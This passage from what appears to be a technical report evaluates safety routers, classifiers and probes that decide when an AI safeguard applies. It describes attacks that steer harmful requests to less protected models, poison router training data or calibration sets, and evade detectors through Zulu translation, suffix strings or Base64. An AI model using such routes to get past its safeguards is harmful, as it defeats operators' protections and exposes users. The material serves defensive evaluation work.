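OpenAI runs such a programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and selected researchers can request more permissive models. OpenAI added one of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also considers what it calls "account trust signals" when its Opus classifiers assess a request, so users who send the same words may be treated differently even if they have never applied to a programme.

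Verification burdens legitimate users. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who paid $2,400 a year objected to having to supply a government ID and a video selfie. People who lack suitable documents, or have good reasons to stay anonymous, may remain on the weaker model even if their work is harmless.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish what they have permission to do. A verified security tester can ask for help breaking into a client's network or someone else's, and the two requests may look the same. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor verified users and can withdraw their access, so its classifiers can still misjudge them. The Codex user who had found GPT-5.2 in the logs went through verification and later reported that the rerouting had returned.

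## Routers built for cost, and deliberate manipulation of the choice

The routers in the last section switch models for safety reasons, but others do it to save money. A company puts a small classifier in front of an expensive model and a cheap one, and uses the expensive one only when a question seems to need it. The company may not think of this classifier as part of its safety system, but if the two models refuse different requests, the classifier's choice can determine whether a request is refused.

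### How a cost router decides

Most cost routers choose before any model has answered. RouteLLM, a widely studied open-source set of routers, learned from about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors pick the better of two answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. For each query $q$, the router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would win, and compares it with a threshold $\alpha$:

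$$\text{model} = \begin{cases} \text{strong} & P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ \text{weak} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The operator sets $\alpha$ from a sample of traffic. If the budget allows the strong model for half of all queries, $\alpha$ is the median score in the sample. This threshold may not suit other traffic. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that thresholds tuned to send half of Chatbot Arena questions to the strong model sent it about 98% of the questions from two standard tests.

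With more than two models, a router can pick the one that maximises

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\hat Q - \lambda\,\hat C$$

where $\hat Q$ is the predicted quality of the answer, $\hat C$ is the predicted cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, use this rule and point out that most routers read only the current message, although 41% of the conversations in one large collection have several turns. A harmful request built up over a conversation may therefore end in a short follow-up that looks easy on its own.

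The labels used in training are also unreliable. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* reports that they often come from a single run, and that a small model that seems good enough in one run may fail when the question is reworded or the answer is sampled again.

### How saving money changes safety

Neither formula rewards a refusal. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested the effect of this using 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, on three RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock.

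| Router | Strong model | Weak model | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 4% |
| BERT classifier | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 48% |
| Random choice | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 50% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 69% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | 10% |

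Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. GPT-4o's refusals in effect became a conditional safeguard, and the last column of the table gives the selector's recall. The matrix factorisation router would let about 96% of plain harmful prompts succeed, nearly twice as many as choosing the model by coin toss. The Bedrock figures can't be used to estimate how many harmful prompts would succeed, because Kassem and colleagues didn't report how often those weak models complied. Newer models have replaced all of the ones in the table, so the rates illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about current products.

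It is unclear why the router sent 48 harmful prompts to the weak model. Of these, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data, and Kassem and colleagues raise the possibility of tampering. A more ordinary explanation is that people who ask for something forbidden on a comparison site may well prefer the model that answers to the one that refuses, and a router trained on their votes would learn that the weak model does better. But Kassem and colleagues also report that the training data for these prompts mostly favours the strong model, which fits neither explanation.

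*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters on nearly 39,000 queries. About half were ordinary tasks, and the rest tested security, a broad category covering harmful requests, malicious instructions, privacy and bias. The more capable model wasn't always the safer one. Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth on ordinary tasks and ninth on security, while a specialised model with 8 billion parameters ranked ninth on ordinary tasks and first on security.

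The table gives each router's score on a scale that takes cost into account, where 0 is random choice and 100 is the oracle. Unfamiliar queries came from sources not in the training data.

| Router | Ordinary tasks, familiar | Security, familiar | Ordinary tasks, unfamiliar | Security, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
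| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |
| SCRouter-L | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |

On unfamiliar security queries, most of the existing routers did about as well as random choice or worse. SCRouter, the researchers' own system, predicts usefulness $\hat Q_U$ and security $\hat Q_S$ separately and mixes them:

$$\hat Q = (1 - w)\,\hat Q_U + w\,\hat Q_S$$

The weight $w$ is a probe's estimate of the probability that the query is a security case, so making a cost router safer in this way adds another selector that can fail. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for security on a harmful request, and model B scores 0.6 and 0.95. If $w$ is 0.95, B wins by 0.93 to 0.33. If the probe wrongly sets $w$ to 0.1, A wins by 0.84 to 0.64. The probe recognised 99.6% of familiar security queries but only 74.2% of unfamiliar ones, so about a quarter of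 the unfamiliar ones were routed as if they were ordinary tasks.

A safety router may also reduce harm less than expected. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares a safety router with a much simpler policy, which always uses the model that did the least harm on the training data. Both were tested on categories of harm held out from training. In pools of two models, average harm was 0.230 with the fixed model and 0.223 with the router. With all 44 models available, the averages were 0.113 and 0.082. In 82–91% of pools, the router sent every request to the model that the simple policy had already chosen. A drawback of the simple policy is that the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

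### Integrity of the choice

The errors described so far happen without anyone trying to fool the router. Shafran and colleagues use "control plane", a term from networking, for the part of a system that decides which models run and on which inputs. Control-plane integrity means that inputs designed to change those decisions cannot do so. It is separate from the robustness of the models. If an attacker causes the wrong model to answer, integrity has failed even if the answer is correct and harmless.

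To make this precise, Shafran and colleagues start from a policy that the operator wants to hold. For a cost router handling $n$ queries, it could be

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(\text{query } j \text{ goes to the strong model}) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An attack succeeds if it makes the policy fail. They found that an attacker could get at least 88% of test queries sent to the strong model on each of four open-source routers, and that commercial routers were vulnerable too.

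A safety policy would instead limit the share of harmful queries that go to the less protected model. This is much harder to enforce than the cost policy because the operator has to know which queries were harmful, not just count entries in a log. If 1,000 of a million queries are harmful and an attacker moves them all to the weak model, the strong model's share of traffic falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

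Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. This could catch someone running up costs, but someone trying to get routed to the weak model would look like a user with simple queries.

### What the attacker can touch

| Access | What the attacker can change | Possible gain | Exposed deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Text that the selector reads | Higher costs for the operator, poorer answers for another user, or a less protected model | Any selector that reads text from users, files, websites or other agents |
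| Training data or supply chain | What the selector learns, or the software that carries requests | The same, plus altered commands and stolen credentials | Selectors trained on public ratings, third-party gateways, shared code |
| Weights and inference code | The selector itself | Removal of the safeguard | Open-weight models and other systems that people run themselves |

A user with access only to the prompt can profit directly from a cost router. If an app charges one cent per question and pays three for the strong model, a user who always gets the strong model gains two cents per question at the app's expense. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also aimed to push routers with hidden internals towards expensive models. Making another person's answers worse is harder, because the attacker has to alter that person's requests.

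The most important manipulation for safety is steering a harmful request to a less protected model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four RouteLLM routers that split 250 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, about evenly between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B. Manipulation raised the share of harmful answers from 43% to 73% on the most affected router. On the other three, the largest increases were 7 to 14 percentage points. Harmful answers made up 10.4% of GPT-4o's output and 76% of Mixtral's. Rerouting alone can at most send every prompt to the least protected model, which here would have made about 76% of answers harmful. The paper also cites a 2025 report from the security company Adversa AI that attackers had steered GPT-5's router to a less protected model.

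Routers in multi-agent systems often read descriptions that other parties wrote, which gives attackers more text to manipulate. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) proposes a router that calculates its choice without reading these descriptions, so false claims in them cannot affect it, although the user's query still can.

Some malicious text arrives only after the router has chosen, for example in a web page that an agent opens. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that on AgentDojo, which tests such cases, even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose before the text arrived. In a separate test, an attacker who knew which model was answering lowered GPT-5.4's rate of noticing planted instructions by 19.6 points. An attacker who controlled the router would know this too, but Bhatti and Vaddina did not test the two attacks together.

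Attackers can also corrupt a router through its training data. *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that tampered ratings could plant hidden behaviour in two trained routers, with success rates of 86% and 98%, but had almost no effect on a router with no trained parameters. The experiment gave the attacker more influence over the training data than one outsider would probably have on a large public site. A company that trains its router on private, checked data is much less exposed.

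The supply chain includes gateways, which forward requests to several model providers through a single connection. They are also called routers, although many do not assess the request. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free gateways and found that nine altered the commands that models sent to users' computers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that 18 of the gateways misused credentials that passed through them. A gateway has access to unencrypted requests and answers, and one request may pass through several gateways. The user sees only the nearest one and cannot check whether a command is the one the model wrote.

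A gateway in this position could also send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose, or bypass a safety classifier, though these counts don't show whether any did. Gateways with honest operators can be compromised too. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, and could read everything that passed through the affected systems. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the gateway in protected hardware that proves which code it is running, so the user's software can check the proof before sending anything. This would establish that the gateway passes on messages unchanged, but a router could still choose a model poorly.

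Attackers have the most influence over routing when they control the model's weights and code. Users of a hosted model can influence its internal router only through what the model reads. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its expert router directly, as in the experiments on unsafe routes in mixture-of-experts models, or delete a steering gate. The same person could usually remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, so protecting only the router would achieve little. If that person redistributes the altered model as the original, other people are at risk.

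Open code also helps attackers target closed systems. Shafran and colleagues found that attacks developed on one router often worked on another, so keeping a router's internals secret offers limited protection.

### Why selectors are attractive targets

A selector must use much less compute than the models it chooses between, or it saves nothing. The smallest version of SCRouter uses a text encoder with 4 million parameters to choose among models with up to 70 billion. A classifier that small may have to rely on surface features, such as the topic or typical wording of a request.

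Kassem and colleagues' results suggest that larger routers do this too. Their matrix factorisation router sent a whole set of very simple arithmetic problems to GPT-4o, although the weak model could answer them equally well. In another test, superficial wording changes switched an average of 98% of the routing decisions from the weak model to the strong one.

When a router uses a threshold, small errors in its scores can change many of its decisions. On one of the routers in the *RerouteGuard* study, manipulation raised the average score by only 1.6 percentage points but moved 90% of the queries meant for the cheap model to the strong one. The scores must have been close to the threshold. An operator who looked only at the average change would have thought the router was almost unaffected.

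Fooling the router can also be easier than defeating the safeguard. Suppose a jailbreak works on a well-protected model 5% of the time. If an attacker can fool the router in 60% of attempts, and the weak model then complies 76% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 46% of attempts. In the cascades that Anthropic's and OpenAI's testers attacked, a flagged request could still face another check, but with a plain cost router, the only remaining protection is whatever the chosen model has.

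### RerouteGuard

RerouteGuard is a filter that tries to remove manipulated requests before they reach the router, which stays unchanged. Its developers began with 38,547 real questions and kept the 11,557 that all four routers classified as easy. They made manipulated versions of these questions using three known types of attack, and used different questions and attack texts for training and testing.

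The filter learns from pairs of requests. A pair gets the label 0 if both requests are normal or both are manipulated, and 1 if there is one of each. Some pairs match a question with its own manipulated version, so the filter can't succeed just by recognising the topic. A small language model turns each request into a list of numbers, and a classifier compares the two lists. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.65\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} + 0.35\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}$$

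where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}$ is the error in labelling pairs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}$ is lower when requests of the same kind have similar representations and requests of different kinds have dissimilar ones.

RerouteGuard compares each new request with four questions known to be normal and blocks the request if it classifies it as different from at least three of them. This takes about 0.009 seconds. The comparisons are important because a version without them wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal questions from tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

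The RerouteGuard filter detected nearly 100% of the known attacks. Combining the votes of all four routers barely helped, because the same manipulation fooled most of them. The paper gives the filter's average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The filter correctly allowed 96% of 11,421 difficult but legitimate questions, the kind for which a company pays for a strong model, and would have blocked the other 460 or so.

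The main tests contained equal numbers of normal and manipulated requests, so they don't show how false alarms can outnumber attacks when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were manipulated, a false alarm rate of 2.5% would mean that only about 4% of the blocked requests were attacks. RerouteGuard blocks the requests it flags, but an operator might do better to send them to the strong model, unless the aim is to control costs.

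The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Attackers who could see only its scores never succeeded, while those with full access to its internals succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% without the defence. A company that keeps the filter private therefore has reason for some confidence, though other researchers might find better attacks.

All of these tests used attempts to push easy questions to the expensive model. The researchers measured how manipulation steers harmful prompts to a weaker model, but did not test whether RerouteGuard stops it. The filter would probably need training on harmful requests, which may look different from the easy questions it learned from. It also does not fix the routing errors that Kassem and colleagues found, because the harmful prompts in their study reached the weak model without any manipulation to detect.

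## Measuring the selector separately from the safeguard

When a test of the complete system produces a harmful answer, the selector may have made the wrong choice, or it may have chosen correctly and the safeguard didn't work. To tell these apart, engineers need two sets of runs, one in which they force the choice and one in which the selector makes it.

### Forcing every choice

Engineers first remove the selector and run every test case through every branch, including the one with no safeguard, scoring the harm each time. They average the scores to fill in the table of $h(c,k)$, the harm that follows when a case of type $c$ gets choice $k$. If every value for one type is high, no selector can protect those cases, and the developer needs a better safeguard.

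The engineers then put the selector back, run the same cases again, and count how often it makes each choice for each type. These counts are the selector's confusion matrix. Combined with the harm table, they give the routing gap.

Each branch needs several runs per case because a model's answers vary. Suppose two branches each give a harmful answer 10% of the time, at random. An engineer who runs both once and picks the better result for each case will find harm in 1% of cases and report a nine-percentage-point gap that no selector could close. *The Capability Frontier* reports ten runs of every prompt on every model. With agents, the best model can change from step to step, and three models over 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion combinations. The study therefore kept one model for each whole task.

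The largest tables of this kind measure correct answers, not safety. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets, with over 400,000 instances, and attributes most of the remaining gap to routers failing to pick a model that can answer. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* lists the average scores: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router, and 91.6 for an oracle that picks the right model for every question. An oracle that picks only one model per dataset scored 73.1, just 1.2 points more than the best router. The routers had apparently learned which models suit each kind of question, but little about individual questions. *The Routing Plateau* reaches a similar conclusion and suggests giving routers more information than the query, such as the beginning of a model's answer. It would help safety evaluators to calculate the gap by type of case, because a selector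 may be unable to close much of a gap calculated case by case.

### A selector that is right 97.65% of the time

Suppose a system has a flat refusal for weapons requests, a fallback to a weaker model for dual-use hacking requests, and a supportive reply for people in distress. Forced runs give the following average harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 that includes the harm of failing a legitimate user.

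| Case type | Refusal | Weaker model | Supportive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Dual-use hacking | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Distress | 60 | 30 | 2 |

The engineers then run 10,000 cases with the real selector.

| Case type | Cases | Sent to refusal | Sent to weaker model | Sent to supportive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,900 | 1,860 | 40 | 0 |
| Dual-use hacking | 8,000 | 80 | 7,900 | 20 |
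| Distress | 100 | 85 | 10 | 5 |

The selector makes the right choice in 9,765 of 10,000 cases, but it misroutes 95 of the 100 people in distress. Total harm is 16,530 points, compared with 10,100 under perfect selection. The routing gap is therefore 6,430 points, or 0.643 per case, and distress cases account for 81% of it.

Accuracy would also mislead a developer with time for only one repair. Correcting all 140 errors on weapons and hacking would raise accuracy to 99.05% and remove 1,220 points of harm. Correcting the 95 distress errors would raise accuracy only to 98.6% but remove 5,210 points. A complete version of the test would add a row for harmless requests and a column for no safeguard.

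### Which cases to include

Plain harmful requests give a baseline for each type of harm, and harmless requests that look harmful show how often the selector fires wrongly where a mistake is most likely. Both sets should come from sources that the selector's builders didn't use for training. Bosco and Srinivasan's gated system refused 12% of harmless prompts from its training distribution but 46% of those from another collection.

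Long inputs need their own test set, since one of the probes built for Gemini missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Conversations in which the harmful request builds up over several turns also need one. Other languages can be just as difficult. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-2, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 3.4% of the attacks translated into Zulu. *SITO*, the test in English and Ukrainian, counts a case as flagged only if the service recommends an action such as blocking or human review. That rule is sensible for any selector, because recording a risk without acting on it doesn't protect anyone.

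For agents, the natural unit of measurement is the action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) scores each action against 23 rules and counts how many harmless actions trigger at least one of them. With a 1% false alarm rate for every rule, the gate would interrupt 1% of harmless actions if the rules all made their mistakes on the same actions, and about 21% if they made them independently. The study also counts a hazardous action as missed when the model behind the gate returns an error.

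The last set of inputs should come from people trying to change the selector's choice. These inputs are most informative when compared with plain versions of the same requests. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 850 harmful requests with and without the string of characters that one jailbreak adds at the end. On Llama-2, MTK detected 94% without the string and 11% with it. Nobody had adapted these published attacks to the detector, so testers who can see its scores would probably evade it more often.

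### Setting the threshold on other data

A threshold chosen on the test cases is bound to fit them. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, the chosen threshold raised no false alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. For new replies of the same kind, the expected false alarm rate was at most about one in 193. The final test used new request templates and source formats, and the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from Luna and 69 of 192 from Sol, errors that a test on the calibration replies would have missed. The stricter threshold had also cut correct detections for Luna from 11 of 19 to 1.

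Separate data also need to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but lowered average detection on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%.

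Cunningham and colleagues got better results with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the thresholds of two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of these conversations, and both systems refused a smaller share in production.

The calibration set also has to be large. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for $m$ independent harmless cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false alarm rate exceeds the target by no more than

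$$u_m = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

At 95% confidence, the bound is 9.6 percentage points for 200 cases, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 cases. The bound is cautious because it holds for any distribution of scores. It gives no guarantee about missed activations, which depend on how the harmful cases score.

### Comparing selectors at the same false activation rate

Any selector can reach 100% recall by activating on every case, so recall means little without the false activation rate. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC measures how well the scores rank cases overall, including at false activation rates that no company would accept. The table shows MTK's results on Llama-2 with the threshold set on real users' prompts.

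| Attack | AUROC | Detected at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| SAA, a template plus a string of characters | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack, which splits the request into parts | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| Average of all twelve attacks | 0.935 | 57.0% |

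MTK has a higher AUROC on the SAA attack than on PAIR, yet it catches far less of SAA because SAA prompts score above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. When the actual false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection for each attack separately, at a stated false alarm rate, preferably 1%. At that rate, none of the detectors that use a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

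A repair for one attack can weaken detection of others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with ones resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. After such a repair, engineers need to rerun the test on all attacks, including those the selector already handled.

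Published results often don't allow a fair comparison. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence for AI agents that use outside tools and compared six published studies of similar systems. Only three of the six reported a usable false positive rate, and each measured it under different conditions.

### One collapse behind a good average

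*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering under conditions closer to real use. Engineers choose the steering strength on separate calibration data and may not adjust it afterwards. The steering is always on, so the benchmark measures a safeguard without a selector, but the same procedure would suit a selector with a fixed threshold.

A method has to pass three criteria, and the benchmark reports all three even if it fails the first.

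1. On ordinary prompts, the model must give the intended answer with an average probability of at least 0.70. This must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering, and there are further limits on accuracy and variance.
2. Accuracy on general knowledge and language tests may fall by at most two percentage points.
3. Under each stress test, the model must retain at least 80% of the probability it gave the intended answer on ordinary prompts.

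The stress tests keep the question but change how it is presented. Some add a rule about whose side to take, assign the model a role, or relabel the answers from A and B to 1 and 2. Others translate the question into Chinese or encode it in Base64, which represents text as letters and digits. Another test builds the steering vector from only 5–15% of the usual data.

Ding and colleagues applied the criteria to two steering methods on four models, with refusal as the intended behaviour. One method, CAA, steers with a difference of averages, and the other, ITI, uses a direction from a linear classifier. All eight combinations failed the first criterion, and seven failed the third. The table shows four of the combinations.

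| Model and method | Probability, ordinary prompts | Probability, Base64 | Average retention | Worst retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, ITI | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.976 | 0.653 |
| Llama-2 7B, CAA | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.920 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAA | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.951 | 0.828 |

The first row has the best average of the eight combinations but also one of the worst collapses. Assigning the model a role raised its probability of the intended answer to 0.88, and gains like this offset most of the loss under Base64.

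The pass in the last row may be misleading, though. The questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 0.5, and under Base64 all eight combinations fell to between 0.46 and 0.51. Gemma passed because steering had so little effect on ordinary prompts that falling to chance still counted as retaining 83%. These fairly small models may also have been unable to read Base64, in which case the results are weak evidence about steering. A test of a selector would similarly need to check that the protected model can understand the disguised request, because a request that neither the selector nor the model can understand does no harm.

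An average estimates how much harm to expect if real cases resemble the test mix, but an attacker can choose the input, so the worst case is closer to what they can achieve. MTK caught 57% on average across the twelve attacks, but someone who translated every request into Zulu would have got about 97% of them through.

The lowest detection rate across several attacks is also the one most likely to be distorted by chance. Suppose a selector's true detection rate is 90% for each of twelve attacks, and engineers test each attack with 20 prompts. There is an 82% chance that the measured rate for at least one attack will be 80% or less. Engineers should retest the attack with the lowest rate on new prompts before treating it as a weakness.

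### What a clean result supports

Suppose a selector catches all $n$ harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the selector misses none of 300 test cases, the result supports a miss rate of no more than 1%. With no misses in 3,000 cases, that limit falls to 0.1%, and a single miss raises it to 0.16%. The limit applies separately to each type of case. A test with 100 distress cases can show only that the selector misses no more than about 3% of such cases, even if it catches all 100.

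The cases must also be independent. The original SAA collection contained many prompts that repeated the same harmful request with different strings of characters at the end. Testing hundreds of such prompts may provide little more information about other requests than testing one, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a set of 850 different requests.

None of this arithmetic covers an attacker who adapts. Suppose one wording always gets past the selector but makes up only one in 10,000 of the harmful requests from which the test cases come. A test of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that wording will get past the selector every time, so the 0.1% limit doesn't apply to them.

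### Monitoring after release

Developers can test a selector in a shadow deployment on live traffic before it takes effect, as Anthropic did with its cascade. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow deployment of a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated text. On the first day, the monitor flagged a star rating as suspicious boilerplate, although about ten sources legitimately repeat it. The developers fixed the error that day; otherwise, the false alarm would have recurred daily. The next 26 days passed without an alarm, which is still compatible with a false alarm on up to one day in nine. A shadow run without alarms also provides no evidence about missed cases, because there may have been nothing to catch.

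Once the selector is live, its log should cover every request, including those it passed. A useful entry contains the score, the threshold and version in use, the branch chosen, and whether the safeguard ran. The last two can differ if the surrounding software has a bug.

Reviewers who read only flagged requests will overestimate recall. Doctors call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if people without biopsies have cancer at the same rates, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal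 scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught only 57%.

A random sample of unflagged requests corrects the bias. If the selector correctly flagged $T$ harmful requests and passed $N$ requests, of which reviewers find a share $\hat p$ harmful in the sample, then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{T}{T + N\hat p}$$

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tried this on a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million online comments in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only 33% of the toxic comments. Of the comments it passed, 4.1% were toxic, and estimating that share to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,250 labels with simple random sampling.

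This takes many more labels when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million requests, the selector passed 989,110, of which 100 were harmful. Reviewers would have to label about 485,000 of those passed requests to get the same relative precision. Wei and colleagues reduce this work by using another classifier to group the content by how likely it is to be harmful. Reviewers then label a random sample from each group, taking more from the groups where the answer is least certain. In their simulations, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide what is harmful.

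Even with a good classifier, the selector's recall remains quite uncertain. Suppose the classifier places 90 of the 100 missed requests in the most suspicious 1%, and reviewers label all 9,891 requests in that group. They also check 10,000 of the rest and find nothing harmful, which is the most likely result. By the $3/n$ rule, the rest could still contain about 294 harmful requests, so the selector's recall could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. A single case can also change such estimates substantially. In an example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected estimate from 77% to 87%.

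A developer with a cascade can collect some of this evidence automatically by sending the second stage a small random sample of the exchanges that the first stage cleared. This finds a first-stage miss only if the second stage can detect it.

User complaints mainly help find false activations, as with the Codex rerouting, and show which kinds of work a classifier misjudges. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because many people never complain. A person in distress who gets a flat refusal, for example, may just leave. A new notice about switching can also increase complaints even if the selector hasn't changed. The people who made the requests rarely report missed activations. Those reports are more likely to come from victims, relatives or outside researchers, often after the harm has happened.

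### Retesting after each update

A selector that reads a model's activations can fail when the developer updates the model, even if nobody changes the selector. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public models, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to later versions of those models. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

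| Update | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct version | 39.6% → 79.1% | 1.01% → 15.12% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 73.8% → 36.5% | fell by about 95% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUROC barely moved because the updates shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which changes how many prompts cross a fixed threshold but not their order. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed both failures. Most of the large changes came from turning a base model into one that follows instructions, which is a bigger step than many routine updates. However, 3 of the 9 updates to models that had mostly received such training already also crossed the limit.

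Developers can restore the false alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold. In nine comparisons, this brought the rate to within 2% of its target. This method needs no new labels, but it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, so developers also need to rerun their harmful cases.

The stored prompts need protection too. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores raises the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

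Inputs can also drift between updates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors the distribution of a classifier's scores for changes. According to the paper, one overall score can hide a change in a single category of harm, and real traffic comes in bursts of related inputs, which can make the false alarm rate differ from the expected rate.

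Shire and Kim found a similar blind spot when they simulated an attacker who controls the model update. For one of three targeted categories of harm, the attack reduced detection in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC check or a check on harmless prompts. A later check on labelled harmful prompts from each category caught all three of these attempts, but it had not yet been tested against an attacker trying to evade it.

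## Setting thresholds, abstaining and choosing a safe default

Most selectors produce a score. A developer has to decide how high the score must be before the safeguard runs, and what the system does when the score is ambiguous or missing.

### What each mistake costs

The comparison of costs that applied to requests sent by both attackers and defenders also gives a threshold for a selector's score. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $L_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving a harmful request unprotected, and $L_{\text{false}}$ the cost of applying the safeguard to a harmless one. The general rule, which Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to make the decision with the lowest expected cost. Here that means intervening when

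$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false activation, the threshold is 1%. About 99% of requests just above that threshold are harmless, so a well-set selector can look far too cautious to someone who reviews only borderline cases. Anthropic's safety margin has the same effect, though the company hasn't published how it weighs the two errors.

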